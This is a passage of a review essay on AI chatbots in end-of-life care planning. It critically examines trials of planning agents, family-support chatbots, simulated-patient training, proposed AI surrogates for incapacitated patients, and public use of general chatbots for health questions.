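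The trial found no significant difference in its primary outcome, readiness to talk to a doctor about end-of-life care. In an earlier study of 76 patients without a control group, average readiness rose from 2.78 to 3.31 on a five-point scale within a month (p = 0.008). In the trial, it rose from 2.84 to 3.37 among patients who had the conversation, the same gain of 0.53, but it also rose from 2.87 to 3.32 among those who had not. Most of the improvement in the earlier study would therefore probably have happened anyway. The evidence for ED GOAL-AI also lacks a control group.

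The nurses' effect on the medical records (31% of patients had their values recorded, against 13%) excludes anything the study nurses wrote. This was one of many secondary outcomes, so it needs confirming. The messages and appointments may also have contributed as much as the conversation, since doctors who have just heard about a patient's values have an obvious reason to bring them up.

A larger trial, *Effect of Emergency Department-Initiated Video-Enhanced Advance Care Planning on Documentation* (Volandes, Bohossian and colleagues, 2026), has since found a similar effect. It randomised 598 emergency patients to usual care or to a programme consisting of a short video, a conversation with a trained clinician and a notice in their electronic record. After three months, 46% of patients in the programme had advance care planning on record, compared with 31% in usual care. For the 94 patients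 who died, raters scored how well care had matched the patient's goals on a ten-point scale. The median score was 10 with the programme and 7 with usual care.

Morrison and colleagues said planning had failed to improve this outcome, so the result matters to the debate about advance care planning. It is less certain than the result on records, because it is based on 53 deaths in one group and 41 in the other, and because a programme that gets more wishes written down may change what raters compare the care with. Mass General Brigham's *Emergency Department Intervention Boosts Advance Care Planning and Goal-Aligned, End-of-Life Care* reports that two of the researchers hold leadership roles in a nonprofit that works on such videos.

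### What a trial of the agent would have to measure

The natural next step is to randomise patients to the agent, a trained nurse or usual care, and to give the agent's and the nurse's patients the same follow-up. If only the nurse's patients got a message to their doctor and an appointment, nobody could tell whether a difference between the two groups came from the conversation or the follow-up.

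The main outcome could be what the patient's own clinicians have recorded six months later. Someone should also check the agent's summary against the recording, because a misheard "don't" could cause harm long after the conversation. For patients who died, raters who don't know which group the patient was in would need to assess whether the care matched the patient's wishes.

The researchers would also need to ask about distress a few days later, when patients have had time to think about question five, and compare the answers with those from the other groups. In ACTION, about one in seven patients found planning conversations with human facilitators upsetting, so some distress is likely even if the agent behaves perfectly. The researchers should also check whether patients' medical questions were answered. If the agent told 40 patients to ask their doctor and 30 never got an answer, it would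 have stayed within its limits but failed those 30 patients.

Reviewers should read every transcript for diagnoses, prognoses and treatment advice, using a definition agreed on beforehand. *AI workflows for serious illness conversations in ED* (Desai, Zhao and Rahman) describes continuing work with clinicians to set the system's boundaries, and that work could supply the definition.

If the nurses again got the values of 31% of their patients on record and the agent did equally well, researchers would need about 340 patients in each of those two groups for an 80% chance of showing that the agent is no more than 10 percentage points worse. Even if all 340 conversations with the agent were free of violations, the true violation rate could still be almost 0.9%, so a hospital that adopted the agent would have to keep reading transcripts long after the trial.

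## Leaving the conversation to people: chatbots that prepare families and clinicians

A chatbot can prepare people for conversations about dying without taking part in them. It can teach a relative how to raise the subject, or play a patient so that a doctor can practise. People still have the conversation with each other, as most Americans in a recent survey wanted.

### What people say they want

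*What Does a Chatbot Know About Life?* (2026) describes the survey, which 203 US adults answered online in 2025. Of these, 75 had a life-limiting illness, and the other 128 were healthy people aged 50 or over. The researchers asked whether they would rather have a planning conversation in person with a medical professional or virtually with a chatbot. The professional was the choice of 73.9%, and only 7.4% chose the chatbot. Another 23.6% were unsure or had no preference. (The figures add up to more than 100%, perhaps because some people ticked two answers.)

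Participants were more willing to use a chatbot for practical tasks, such as finding somewhere to get treatment or preparing questions for an appointment. Far fewer thought it could give them comfort and emotional support. The wording of the question may have exaggerated this difference, because it was about where a chatbot could provide "accurate information", and comfort isn't a kind of information.

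People felt more comfortable with the idea if their doctor promised to follow up face to face and if the chatbot identified itself as a chatbot at the start. They also preferred typing to speaking. That counts against a voice agent like ED GOAL-AI, although most of its users found it acceptable after trying it.

Ill and healthy participants gave similar answers about chatbots. The ill had thought more about the end of life (6.7% had not thought about it at all, against 19.5% of the healthy), but the groups differed significantly on only one of 11 health tasks, with the ill more likely to trust a chatbot to help find the right specialist. If the 11 comparisons were independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one significant difference by chance alone. The survey was also small enough that it could easily have missed a gap of 15 percentage points between the groups in the preference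 for a professional.

Most of these answers are guesses about an unfamiliar experience, as only 58.9% of participants had ever used a chatbot. The question also implied that a professional would be available. One participant on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, thought a professional would be ideal but added, "There just isn't time though." People in that position may not have the conversation at all without a chatbot.

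### Ten days of messages in Hong Kong

In ChatACP, a chatbot and a nurse work with the same families. *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members* (Wang and Chu, 2026) is a protocol for testing it with relatives of frail nursing-home residents. There are no results yet; the team planned to start recruiting in September 2026 and expects to publish in September 2028.

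The programme is for relatives because older Chinese people often leave these decisions to their adult children, and because family objections kept many older people from planning in an earlier trial. It divides the work as follows.

| Who or what | Task |
|---|---|
| Daily messages and short videos | Teach a topic a day for ten days, from what planning is to how to talk to the doctor |
| Chatbot | Answers questions about planning at any hour, in simple language |
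| Research assistants | Read every chatbot conversation daily and report wrong or improper answers |
| Nurse | Corrects those answers, supports distressed relatives and telephones those who are still not ready to act |

The chatbot runs on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, and draws on local guidelines and a list of common questions. Its instructions forbid clinical advice. If Mr Novak lived in one of these homes, his daughter could ask the chatbot what a feeding tube does. She would have to ask his doctor whether he needs one. The nurse could help her raise the subject without sounding as if she had given up on him.

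The daily reading is a better safeguard than an instruction alone, but it catches a mistake only after the relative has seen it. The nurse is also on duty only from 9 to 6 on weekdays, so a relative who gets upset while reading about a parent's death on a Saturday night will be told to contact somebody who is not there until Monday. An out-of-hours telephone number would be an easy improvement.

The pilot is to enrol 60 relatives from six homes. A statistician will pair the homes by type, public or private, and randomly assign one of each pair to ChatACP. Relatives in the other homes will get a standard handout. Randomising whole homes, as ACTION did with hospitals, reduces statistical power, because relatives at the same home tend to resemble each other. With m people per home and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective sample size is the number of people divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.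 If ρ is 0.05, 60 relatives in groups of ten provide about as much information as 41 independent participants.

Wang and Chu accept that the pilot is too small to show whether ChatACP works. They are running it mainly to decide whether a full trial is worthwhile, and have set thresholds in advance, including 50% recruitment, 70% retention and 100% safety. They will judge safety from problems that participants report. They have set no threshold for the chatbot's error rate, although the assistants will read every conversation and could easily count the mistakes.

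The team will measure how ready relatives are and ask about six practical steps, such as talking to the resident about life-sustaining treatment, at the start, after the programme and three months later. Asking about behaviour is better than only asking people how they feel just after a chat. But relatives in the ChatACP group get messages, videos, a chatbot and possibly calls from a nurse, so a good result would not show that the chatbot contributed anything. Asking both groups how ready they are on day ten, before the nurse starts telephoning, would at least separate the effect of her calls from that of the other parts.

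The programme also aims to change families' belief that aggressive treatment is best, which Wang and Chu describe as a barrier. That belief is often mistaken, but some residents do want every treatment, and a relative who has spent ten days learning that aggressive treatment isn't best may find that wish harder to accept. None of the planned measures tests whether relatives end up knowing what the resident wants.

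### Practising on a simulated patient

Clinicians usually practise these conversations with actors, who are expensive and hard to schedule. A chatbot can play the patient at any hour, and if it says something medically false, no real patient hears it.

*A Large Language Model–Driven System for Advance Care Planning Training* (Tan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system with three "agents", or separately instructed language models. One teaches the principles of advance care planning, another plays a patient or relative, and the third gives the trainee feedback. Real conversations were hard to obtain, so the team had GPT-4o write the training material: 4,364 short dialogues based on published guidance, 671 simulated consultations and a critique of each consultation.

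Eleven experts and GPT-4o then rated the system on five-point scales. The adapted models beat the unadapted ones on most measures, but further training did not always help. The teaching agent did best with careful instructions alone, while the feedback agent did best with both instructions and further training. The experts rated the feedback agent's information 4.88 with both, compared with 4.21 with instructions alone.

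GPT-4o rated models trained on its own writing, and it may favour text that resembles its own. The experts provide a useful check because they did not know which model they were rating, but they saw only five teaching dialogues, ten simulated consultations and three critiques. The critiques used for training are also suspiciously uniform. Nearly all list four strengths and three weaknesses, so a model trained on them may list four strengths even when a doctor has treated a patient badly.

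Tan and colleagues tested the system's writing, but nobody has yet shown that trainees learn from it. *Enhancing healthcare providers' advance care planning competence with large language models* (Tan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that will test this. The trial will randomly assign 66 health workers to the chatbot or a manual and measure their competence immediately, after three months and after six months. With 33 people in each group, it will have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, so it could miss a moderate but worthwhile benefit.

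*Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a completed American trial that randomised 51 students and clinicians to half an hour of either reading or practice with SOPHIE, an animated patient with incurable lung cancer. Before and after, everyone talked to an actor playing a patient. Neither the actors nor four other raters, who watched the recordings, knew who had trained with SOPHIE. The SOPHIE group improved more in empathy, clarity and involving patients in decisions.

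The size of the benefit is less certain than those results suggest, because the SOPHIE group started worse. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), gives the average scores as a share of the maximum.

| Group | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPHIE | 52% | 67% | 15 points |
| Reading | 59% | 65% | 6 points |

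The two groups finished almost level. Low first scores tend to rise anyway, so part of the SOPHIE group's larger gain may be due to chance differences between the groups. The benefit of SOPHIE is 2 points if starting scores don't predict final scores, 9 if starting differences carry over completely, and in between if they carry over partly. Haut and colleagues checked the skill with the clearest imbalance at the start by leaving out people with extreme starting scores, and the SOPHIE group still gained twice as much (16 points against 8). So the practice probably helped, at least for the few minutes until the second conversation. The trial did not measure whether the skills lasted, or compare SOPHIE with practising with an actor.

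Participants rated SOPHIE's feedback at 4.7 out of 5 but its realism at 3.4, and some found it "creepy". *EmoPatient* (2026) argues that designers of simulated patients have mostly neglected how emotions change during a conversation. This matters in palliative care training because a doctor who practises on simulated patients who calm down after one kind sentence is poorly prepared for a real patient who stays angry.

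A chatbot playing a patient can also switch roles. In *Large language model–based simulated patient training for heart failure palliative care communication*, Kishikawa, Morita and Kodera (2026) had 11 physicians in Tokyo each talk to a simulated patient, and in one session the model began acting as the doctor. One such session in 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 41%. The switch did little harm in this case because the physician noticed and stopped. The other ten physicians felt more knowledgeable and more confident afterwards, but their ratings of how well they responded to patients' emotions barely changed, and the study had no control group.

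None of these studies measured whether the training affected patients. However, NIH Collaboratory's *Video Decision Aid and Clinician Communication Training Boost Advance Care Planning* (2025) reports a trial in cancer clinics where training for clinicians, together with a video for patients, led to more documented advance care planning.

### An email the day before

Reminders are much simpler than any of these systems. Researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston tested them with 160 clinicians and 1,051 patients who were starting a treatment associated with a poor prognosis (ecancer, 2026). One reminder was an email to the clinician the day before a visit, and the other was a letter and questionnaire posted to the patient (*Clinician 'Nudges' Foster End-of-Life Conversations in Cancer Care*, EMJ, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned patients to one reminder, both or neither.

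The odds of a recorded serious illness conversation within 60 days were 79% higher with both prompts than with neither. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and they can make a change sound bigger than it is. HealthDay's *Patient clinician directed nudges increase rates of serious illness conversations* (2026) gives the plain percentages.

| | No letter to patient | Letter to patient |
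|---|---|---|
| No email to clinician | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| Email to clinician | 16.7% | 17.3% |

The two prompts together therefore produced one more recorded conversation for about every 15 patients. Nearly all of the gain came from the email. Across all groups, 17.0% of patients had a recorded conversation if their clinician got the email, compared with 10.6% if not. The rates were 13.8% with the letter and 13.6% without it, and by a simple calculation the letter is unlikely to have added more than about 4 percentage points.

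This weakens the case for chatbots that prepare patients, since the letter and questionnaire were meant to do the same job. But the letter may have helped a little. When the researchers also searched clinicians' free-text notes, they found conversations with 32.5% of patients who had both prompts and 28.8% of those whose clinician alone was prompted. *Clinician and patient directed communication strategies*, an earlier trial, found that neither kind of prompt worked by itself but that the combination produced a marginal increase (p = 0.049). The two trials may have had different results because the clinician prompt in the earlier one compared doctors with their peers.

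Cody Cotner, one of the Boston researchers, said that conversations go deeper when patients arrive prepared. That may be true, but a count of recorded conversations doesn't measure how deep they went.

### A person who telephones

*Interventions to Improve Advance Care Planning Documentation in the Electronic Health Record* (2025) reports a larger trial that compared written material with human help. The 5,810 seriously ill patients, from 50 Californian clinics, had no directive or similar medical orders on file. One group of clinics sent patients a directive to fill in. A second group also sent a link to PREPARE, a planning website with videos in simple language. The third added a health navigator, a staff member who contacted patients and offered help.

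After two years, 13.7% of patients who got only the form had a document on file, compared with 12.7% of those who also got the website and 19.8% of those who had a navigator as well. After adjustment for differences between patients and clinics, adding a navigator to the website raised the share with a document by 5.5 percentage points, or one more document for every 18 patients. The true increase could be from 0.8 to 10.2 points. Every group got some help, so the trial cannot show how many patients would have completed a document without any.

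PREPARE is the closest thing to a chatbot in this trial. It is free, available at night, and lets people take their time, but adding it made no detectable difference. One possible explanation is that patients respond better to a person. Another is that patients have to visit a website themselves, while a navigator contacts them. *Improving Advance Care Planning for Seriously Ill Primary Care Patients* (Sudore and Walling, 2025) reports that navigators reached out to 91% of their patients, while only 64% of patients opened the electronic message. If persistence matters most, a chatbot that contacts patients might do nearly as well as a navigator. The navigators also worked from scripts and a manual of more than 50 pages, which suggests that software could do some of their job.

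More skilled help may lead more patients to plan. HealthDay (2021) reports a trial with 759 older patients who were frail or otherwise vulnerable. Among those offered a nurse navigator, 42.2% had planning on record, compared with 3.7% in usual care. The patients and the measure differed from those in California, so the nurses' training may explain only part of the larger effect.

### Whose time it saves

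Given these trials, a chatbot has to work better than an email that costs almost nothing, or do a navigator's work for less money, rather than just outperform a leaflet.

The best argument for the chatbot is that staff time is scarce. An email can remind a doctor to have the conversation but doesn't free up time for it. Navigators are expensive too. I.M. Matters' *Advance care planning increased with patient-facing interventions* (2025) summarises an editorial on the Californian trial, which questioned whether clinics could justify hiring navigators without evidence that they change the use of health care. In this trial they did not. Some of the work can go to people with less training. Center for Health Care Strategies' *Effect of a community health worker intervention on acute care use* describes a trial in which community health workers helped veterans with advanced cancer to plan and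 checked their symptoms, and the veterans needed less acute care. The symptom checks may explain that result, and these workers also have to be paid.

But a supervised chatbot also takes up staff time. Suppose a nurse's planning call lasts 30 minutes, and an assistant needs five minutes to read each patient's chatbot conversation. If a share q of patients still need the nurse, the chatbot saves 30 − 5 − 30q minutes per patient. That is ten minutes if half of the patients need the nurse, and zero if five in six do. ChatACP could save little or no time, because it enrols only relatives who have barely thought about planning and offers a call to all who are not yet taking action after ten days.

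A fair trial would send every clinician the email and then randomise patients to a chatbot, a navigator or nothing more. Raising the share of recorded conversations from 17% to 22% would be worthwhile, and the trial would need about 980 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. The researchers should also log all the time staff spend reading transcripts, correcting answers and returning calls.

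## From helping patients decide to speaking for them: AI surrogates

Every chatbot described so far talks with people who can still correct it. If PreCare's summary of a conversation gets someone's wishes wrong, that person can read it and object. An AI surrogate is a program for patients who can no longer do that. It predicts what they would choose now, based on what they said, wrote or chose in the past.

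Suppose Mr Novak had recorded his thoughts with a chatbot, and the doctor in the emergency department asked it whether he would want a breathing tube. The program could play back what he said about his daughter's garden and still be serving as a record of his reflections. But answering "He would refuse" would mean interpreting his words for a situation he never discussed, and judging whether his heart and lungs could still recover enough for him to go home. The doctor would probably treat that answer as a recommendation, which a reflection aid should never give.

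### An agent that fifteen people trained

In Singapore, Sim, Quek and colleagues built ACPAgent, a prototype of such a surrogate, and asked 15 people to train it to speak for them (*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, 2025). The participants' average age was 53. Six had a life-limiting illness, and six could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them.

Participants first picked the activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagree. In each one, they decided whether they would want CPR before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons. They then said whether they agreed and explained what the agent had missed, and they could change their preferences before the next scenario. The "training"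 was simulated. The program added each person's latest answers to GPT-4o's instructions and left the model itself unchanged.

Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but its recommendation matched the choice they had already made in only 56 (74.7%). In the other nine cases, they accepted the agent's reasoning even though it had recommended the opposite of what they chose. The lower figure is the better measure of a surrogate, because an unconscious patient cannot consider the agent's reasoning and come to agree with it.

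A rule that ignored everything participants said about themselves would have matched 53 of the 75 choices (70.7%) by choosing CPR in the two scenarios with a better prognosis and refusing it in the other three. Even at 74.7%, the agent matched only three more, a difference that could easily be chance.

In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, warns against treating 86.7% as a measure of success, because people may simply have gone along with the agent. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, which describes a "patient co-pilot" under development at the National University of Singapore, presents the same figure less cautiously, as the result of an early prototype.

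The paper's title comes from a participant who said she did not know how to speak for herself, but the bot gave her the words. A good reflection aid should do this, but Choo worries that someone who adopts the model's phrasing may also adopt its position. The nine changes of mind make this worry reasonable. If the agent later repeats those words to a doctor as the patient's own, nobody will be able to tell where they came from.

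### What they would and would not delegate

Some participants would have given the agent a lot of authority. One preferred it to a doctor or to her relatives, who might "want you to live no matter what". Another thought the wishes she had recorded with a clear mind should override her family's emotions. A man whose mother had wanted a quiet death remembered panicking and telling the doctor the wrong thing, which a record of her wishes might have prevented.

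Others refused to let the agent decide. One man had accepted four of its five recommendations, but said of decisions about life support, "It's a very painful decision [...] so the bot cannot make it". Another trusted only doctors. A woman who trusted the agent because she had trained it still wanted a human to witness the process. Several people also asked it for information that no program can reliably supply, such as how much they would suffer.

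Sim and colleagues sort these wishes into four roles: a tool that draws out patients' values, an educational tool, a legal proxy, and a proxy whose decisions need a person's approval. They favour a compromise, an "advocate" that puts the patient's case to families and clinicians without replacing their judgment. An advocate that makes up new arguments goes further beyond a reflection aid than one that repeats the patient's own.

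One participant chose CPR in four of the five scenarios, although she knew it seldom works, because she wanted her children to know that somebody had tried. That reasoning would be hard for any program to predict, and a model told only that she disliked suffering might well have refused CPR on her behalf.

### How often relatives guess wrong

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed argument for AI surrogates. Earlier researchers had proposed predicting a patient's wishes from the wishes of people of similar age, sex and background, and critics objected that this ignores the patient's own values. The personalised version, or P4, would be a language model fine-tuned on the patient's emails, medical records, questionnaire answers or recorded talks with doctors. The paper argues that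 human surrogates often guess wrong, that a model trained on the patient's own words might guess better, and that respecting patients means following the better guess.

Good evidence supports the premise about human surrogates. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report a systematic review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin.

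Earp and colleagues call this barely better than chance, which is an exaggeration if chance means tossing a coin. But surrogates, despite knowing the patient, did no better than a simple rule that Shalowitz and colleagues also tested, which used no information about the individual. The rule was to assume that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise to assume that they don't. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

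The main objection is that many surrogates are not trying to predict anything. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. This suggests that many families would not act on a better prediction. It doesn't explain the 68%, because the researchers behind that figure asked surrogates for predictions.

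Human surrogates may also be able to improve their predictions. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit from discussing treatment beforehand, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies from the 1990s that suggest there is one. In one of them, surrogates predicted better if they had listened to the patient discussing values with a researcher. Hearing a recording of Mr Novak's conversation with a reflection aid might help his daughter in the same way, without any program predicting his choice.

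### Whether a model would guess better

Earp and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had tested a P4. They reasoned from successes at other tasks, such as language models predicting people's film ratings. The main objection, made in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, is that people can read clear evidence of a patient's wishes for themselves, and that a P4 can't infer those wishes from unrelated material such as emails about holidays and parking.

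The best reply is that useful evidence may be scattered through thousands of messages. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that finds an old email from a man called John. Saddened by a friend's father's stroke, John had written that he would never want to be kept alive like that. The model would be valuable mainly for finding the email, which it could show to John's family without adding a prediction.

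Other critics fear that a fine-tuned model would revert to the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues answer that developers can adjust how strongly the personal material influences the model, and that only experiments can show whether this is enough.

Several recent experiments are relevant, though none has tested a model fine-tuned on a patient's own writing. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether they would want CPR. The researchers, who included two of the P4's critics, built three models with ordinary machine learning rather than a language model. One used demographic facts, another the kind of information found in medical records, and the third richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best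 was right 70.6% of the time. As with ACPAgent, this accuracy means little without a baseline. If 65% of a group want CPR, for example, a program that always predicts "yes" is right 65% of the time.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, using 50 cancer patients simulated from the answers of real ones. Each simulated patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a further experiment that varied the number of examples, accuracy was 53% with five examples, little better than guessing, and 64% with ten. Adding more examples beyond ten improved it little.

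The same team's 2026 conference poster, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, reports higher scores for 605 simulated kidney patients choosing between two donor kidneys. GPT-4 predicted the choice correctly 75.5% of the time when given one earlier choice and 80.0% when given five. Most people want a kidney that works for longer and arrives sooner, so a model can get many of the answers right without any information about the individual. The higher scores therefore don't show that GPT-4 had learned more about these patients.

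The simulated patients are also a limitation. The team generated their choices from a statistical model of the kind in which a patient picks option A over option B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B)),

where U is the total value of an option to that patient. If A is better by one unit, the patient picks it 73% of the time, so even a predictor that knew the patient's values exactly would be wrong in 27% of such cases. This randomness imitates human inconsistency, but a formula does not become frightened or change its mind after a bad night.

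Results were less encouraging in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), where language models saw 20 examples of a person's moral judgments about which patient should receive a kidney, then predicted further judgments. The examples led to little or no systematic improvement in their predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples reached 82% accuracy when people had to pick a patient, so the examples contained enough information and the language models failed to use it. Judging who deserves a kidney differs from choosing one's own treatment, but both depend on personal values.

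Overall, the tested systems do about as well as relatives, but relatives mostly did not answer the questions used in the tests. It will be hard to find out how the systems do with real patients. Ahmad, a researcher planning AI surrogates with data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, says in *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* that he can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. The results would therefore leave out patients who die, including those who died because treatment was wrongly refused.

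### Whether the better guess should decide

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides the usual standard for surrogates into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that this is the right thing to do. Even a very accurate prediction would help only with the factual question.

Some philosophers object that respecting patients means acting on their reasons, which a program cannot appreciate. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If a grandfather has said that he would refuse treatment in a coma, his family can respect his wish without understanding his reasons. This reply is convincing when the model works from what a patient said about treatment, but less so when it works from browsing history, because a patient browsing the web isn't expressing a wish about treatment.

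Patients may also care how others reach the decision. Earp and colleagues would therefore make the P4 voluntary and let people choose which data it uses. They cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still prioritized involving their family after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the separate worry that an accurate predictor might oblige families and doctors to follow it, even when they think another choice would be better for the patient. Earp and colleagues want the predictor to inform surrogates, not replace them. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. Even if they do, a daughter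 who overrules a prediction of "90% likely to refuse" may feel that she has to justify herself.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. If a program wrongly predicts that Mr Novak would want a breathing tube, doctors can remove it later, though he may suffer in the meantime. If it wrongly predicts that he would refuse the tube, he may die that night. A surrogate program should therefore need stronger evidence to recommend refusing a treatment that could restore someone's health than to recommend trying it.

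Some groups may face more of these errors than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often under-document the wishes of marginalised patients, and that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely to have do-not-resuscitate orders. A model could not tell from the records alone whether a patient wanted treatment or had never been asked.

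The case for an AI surrogate is strongest for people who have nobody else to speak for them. For a growing number of people, Choo says, the choice is "AI versus nothing, or a stranger who has never met them". But the stranger could use the simple rule that Shalowitz and colleagues tested, so an AI surrogate should have to do better than that rule.

### Recorded at 60, used at 78

In a hypothetical case, Ms Lind, a proofreader with no close family, tells a planning chatbot at 60, "If I can't read or live on my own, let me go." By 78 she has lost most of her sight and lives in a care home. Then she gets pneumonia and becomes too confused to decide about treatment. Her doctor thinks a week on a ventilator would probably get her back to the care home. Both of her conditions for refusing treatment now apply, so an AI surrogate that relies on the old conversation would refuse the ventilator for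 her.

But at the home she listens to audiobooks every afternoon and has made two close friends. She may no longer believe what she said at 60, when she could only imagine this life.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* covers 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at some point. That figure overstates how often an old answer is wrong, because it includes patients who changed their minds and then changed back. The review also mentions a study that assessed patients twice over six years. Fewer than a quarter of them had changed their goals.

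A rough calculation shows what such rates could mean over 18 years. Let d be the chance that someone's yes-or-no answer is different six years later. If changes in either direction are equally likely, and each six-year period is independent of the last, the chance that the answer at 78 matches the answer at 60 is

½ + ½(1 − 2d)³.

If d is 10%, this comes to 76%. If d is 25%, it is 56%, so a model that perfectly reproduced Ms Lind's views at 60 would do worse than the average relative. The real decline is probably slower, since some people never change their minds. Healthy people of 60 may also differ from the seriously ill patients in the review.

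An AI surrogate could try to predict how her views had developed, for instance from how other people's views change with age. But that would treat her as an average member of a group, which is the problem the P4 was supposed to solve. Earp and colleagues suggest using recent personal data, which might include messages to her new friends, if she had agreed to that.

Asking her again while she can still answer would be simpler. If the chatbot had last asked her at 72, the chance of a match at 78 would be 90% or 75%, instead of 76% or 56%. The best times to ask are probably after a hospital stay or a move into care, since changes in health can change people's minds. One participant in Singapore wanted the agent to be a "buddy" that kept up with her as she aged, but also worried about a program that never stopped learning. Sim and colleagues recommend stating who may update the agent and what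 can trigger a change, and logging the reason for each major change.

If nobody has asked Ms Lind since she was 60, her doctor needs her exact words and their date more than a prediction. "If I can't read" suggests that she dreaded losing books, and the doctor could learn about the audiobooks by calling the care home. She might still have refused the ventilator, but the doctor would have good reason to try it for a week and ask her when she wakes up.

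## When people ask a general-purpose chatbot what is wrong with them or how long they have

Most people who ask a chatbot about an illness use ChatGPT or one of its rivals, not a planning tool or an AI surrogate. They type in the symptom and ask what it means. Rahman and colleagues treated a diagnosis from ED GOAL-AI as a fault and ended the conversation, but general-purpose chatbots routinely suggest causes because their users ask for them. Whether they should defer to a clinician instead depends partly on how good their answers are and partly on what people would have done without them.

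### Three hundred million people a week

KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March. In the previous year, 32% had asked an AI chatbot about their physical or mental health, while 80% had asked a health professional and 68% had used a search engine. About one adult in six had used a chatbot to help decide whether to seek medical care. Most users wanted a quick answer, but 28% said a major reason was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone. Someone with cancer may well open a scan report on a Friday evening and have nobody to ask about it until Monday.

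In January, OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, and it gave a small group of users a separate space for health questions. By July, the weekly number had passed 300 million, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and OpenAI was opening its health feature to adults across the United States. Users can connect their medical records and the data their phones collect, which ChatGPT can then use in any conversation. By default, it asks permission first. OpenAI dropped the separate space because people with access to it had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. Other large technology companies have also launched health products, KFF notes, and OpenAI sells a separate version to healthcare organisations.

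In January, OpenAI said the health feature was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The July announcement doesn't repeat that sentence. It says ChatGPT can make mistakes, does not replace the care and judgment of medical professionals, and can help people consider the options their doctor has discussed.

Neither statement limits the model's scope, because saying what a product is for doesn't prevent the model from doing something else. Not all doctors want to stop chatbots from suggesting what might be wrong. The American Academy of Family Physicians, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, includes brainstorming possible causes of symptoms among the low-stakes uses in which chatbots can be helpful.

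### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether chatbots help the public with such questions. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the trial, in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios that doctors had written. One was about a young man with a severe headache after a night out, another about a new mother who was exhausted and constantly out of breath. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used a language model, and the control group used their usual methods, such as a web search or their own judgment.

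The people who used a language model did no better than the control group, although the models did well when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Sumant Ranji, a patient-safety researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, writes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the models' accuracy "dropped dramatically" when real people supplied the information.

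Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information too. Small differences in wording could produce very different answers. Many replies mixed good and bad advice, and people struggled to tell which was which. If someone playing the new mother typed only that she was exhausted, for instance, a model might reasonably give advice about sleep and not address her breathing.

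A real patient can look at her own legs when a chatbot asks whether they are swollen, which a participant acting out a scenario can't do. But participants had the important facts on a page in front of them, which a frightened patient doesn't, and still left some out.

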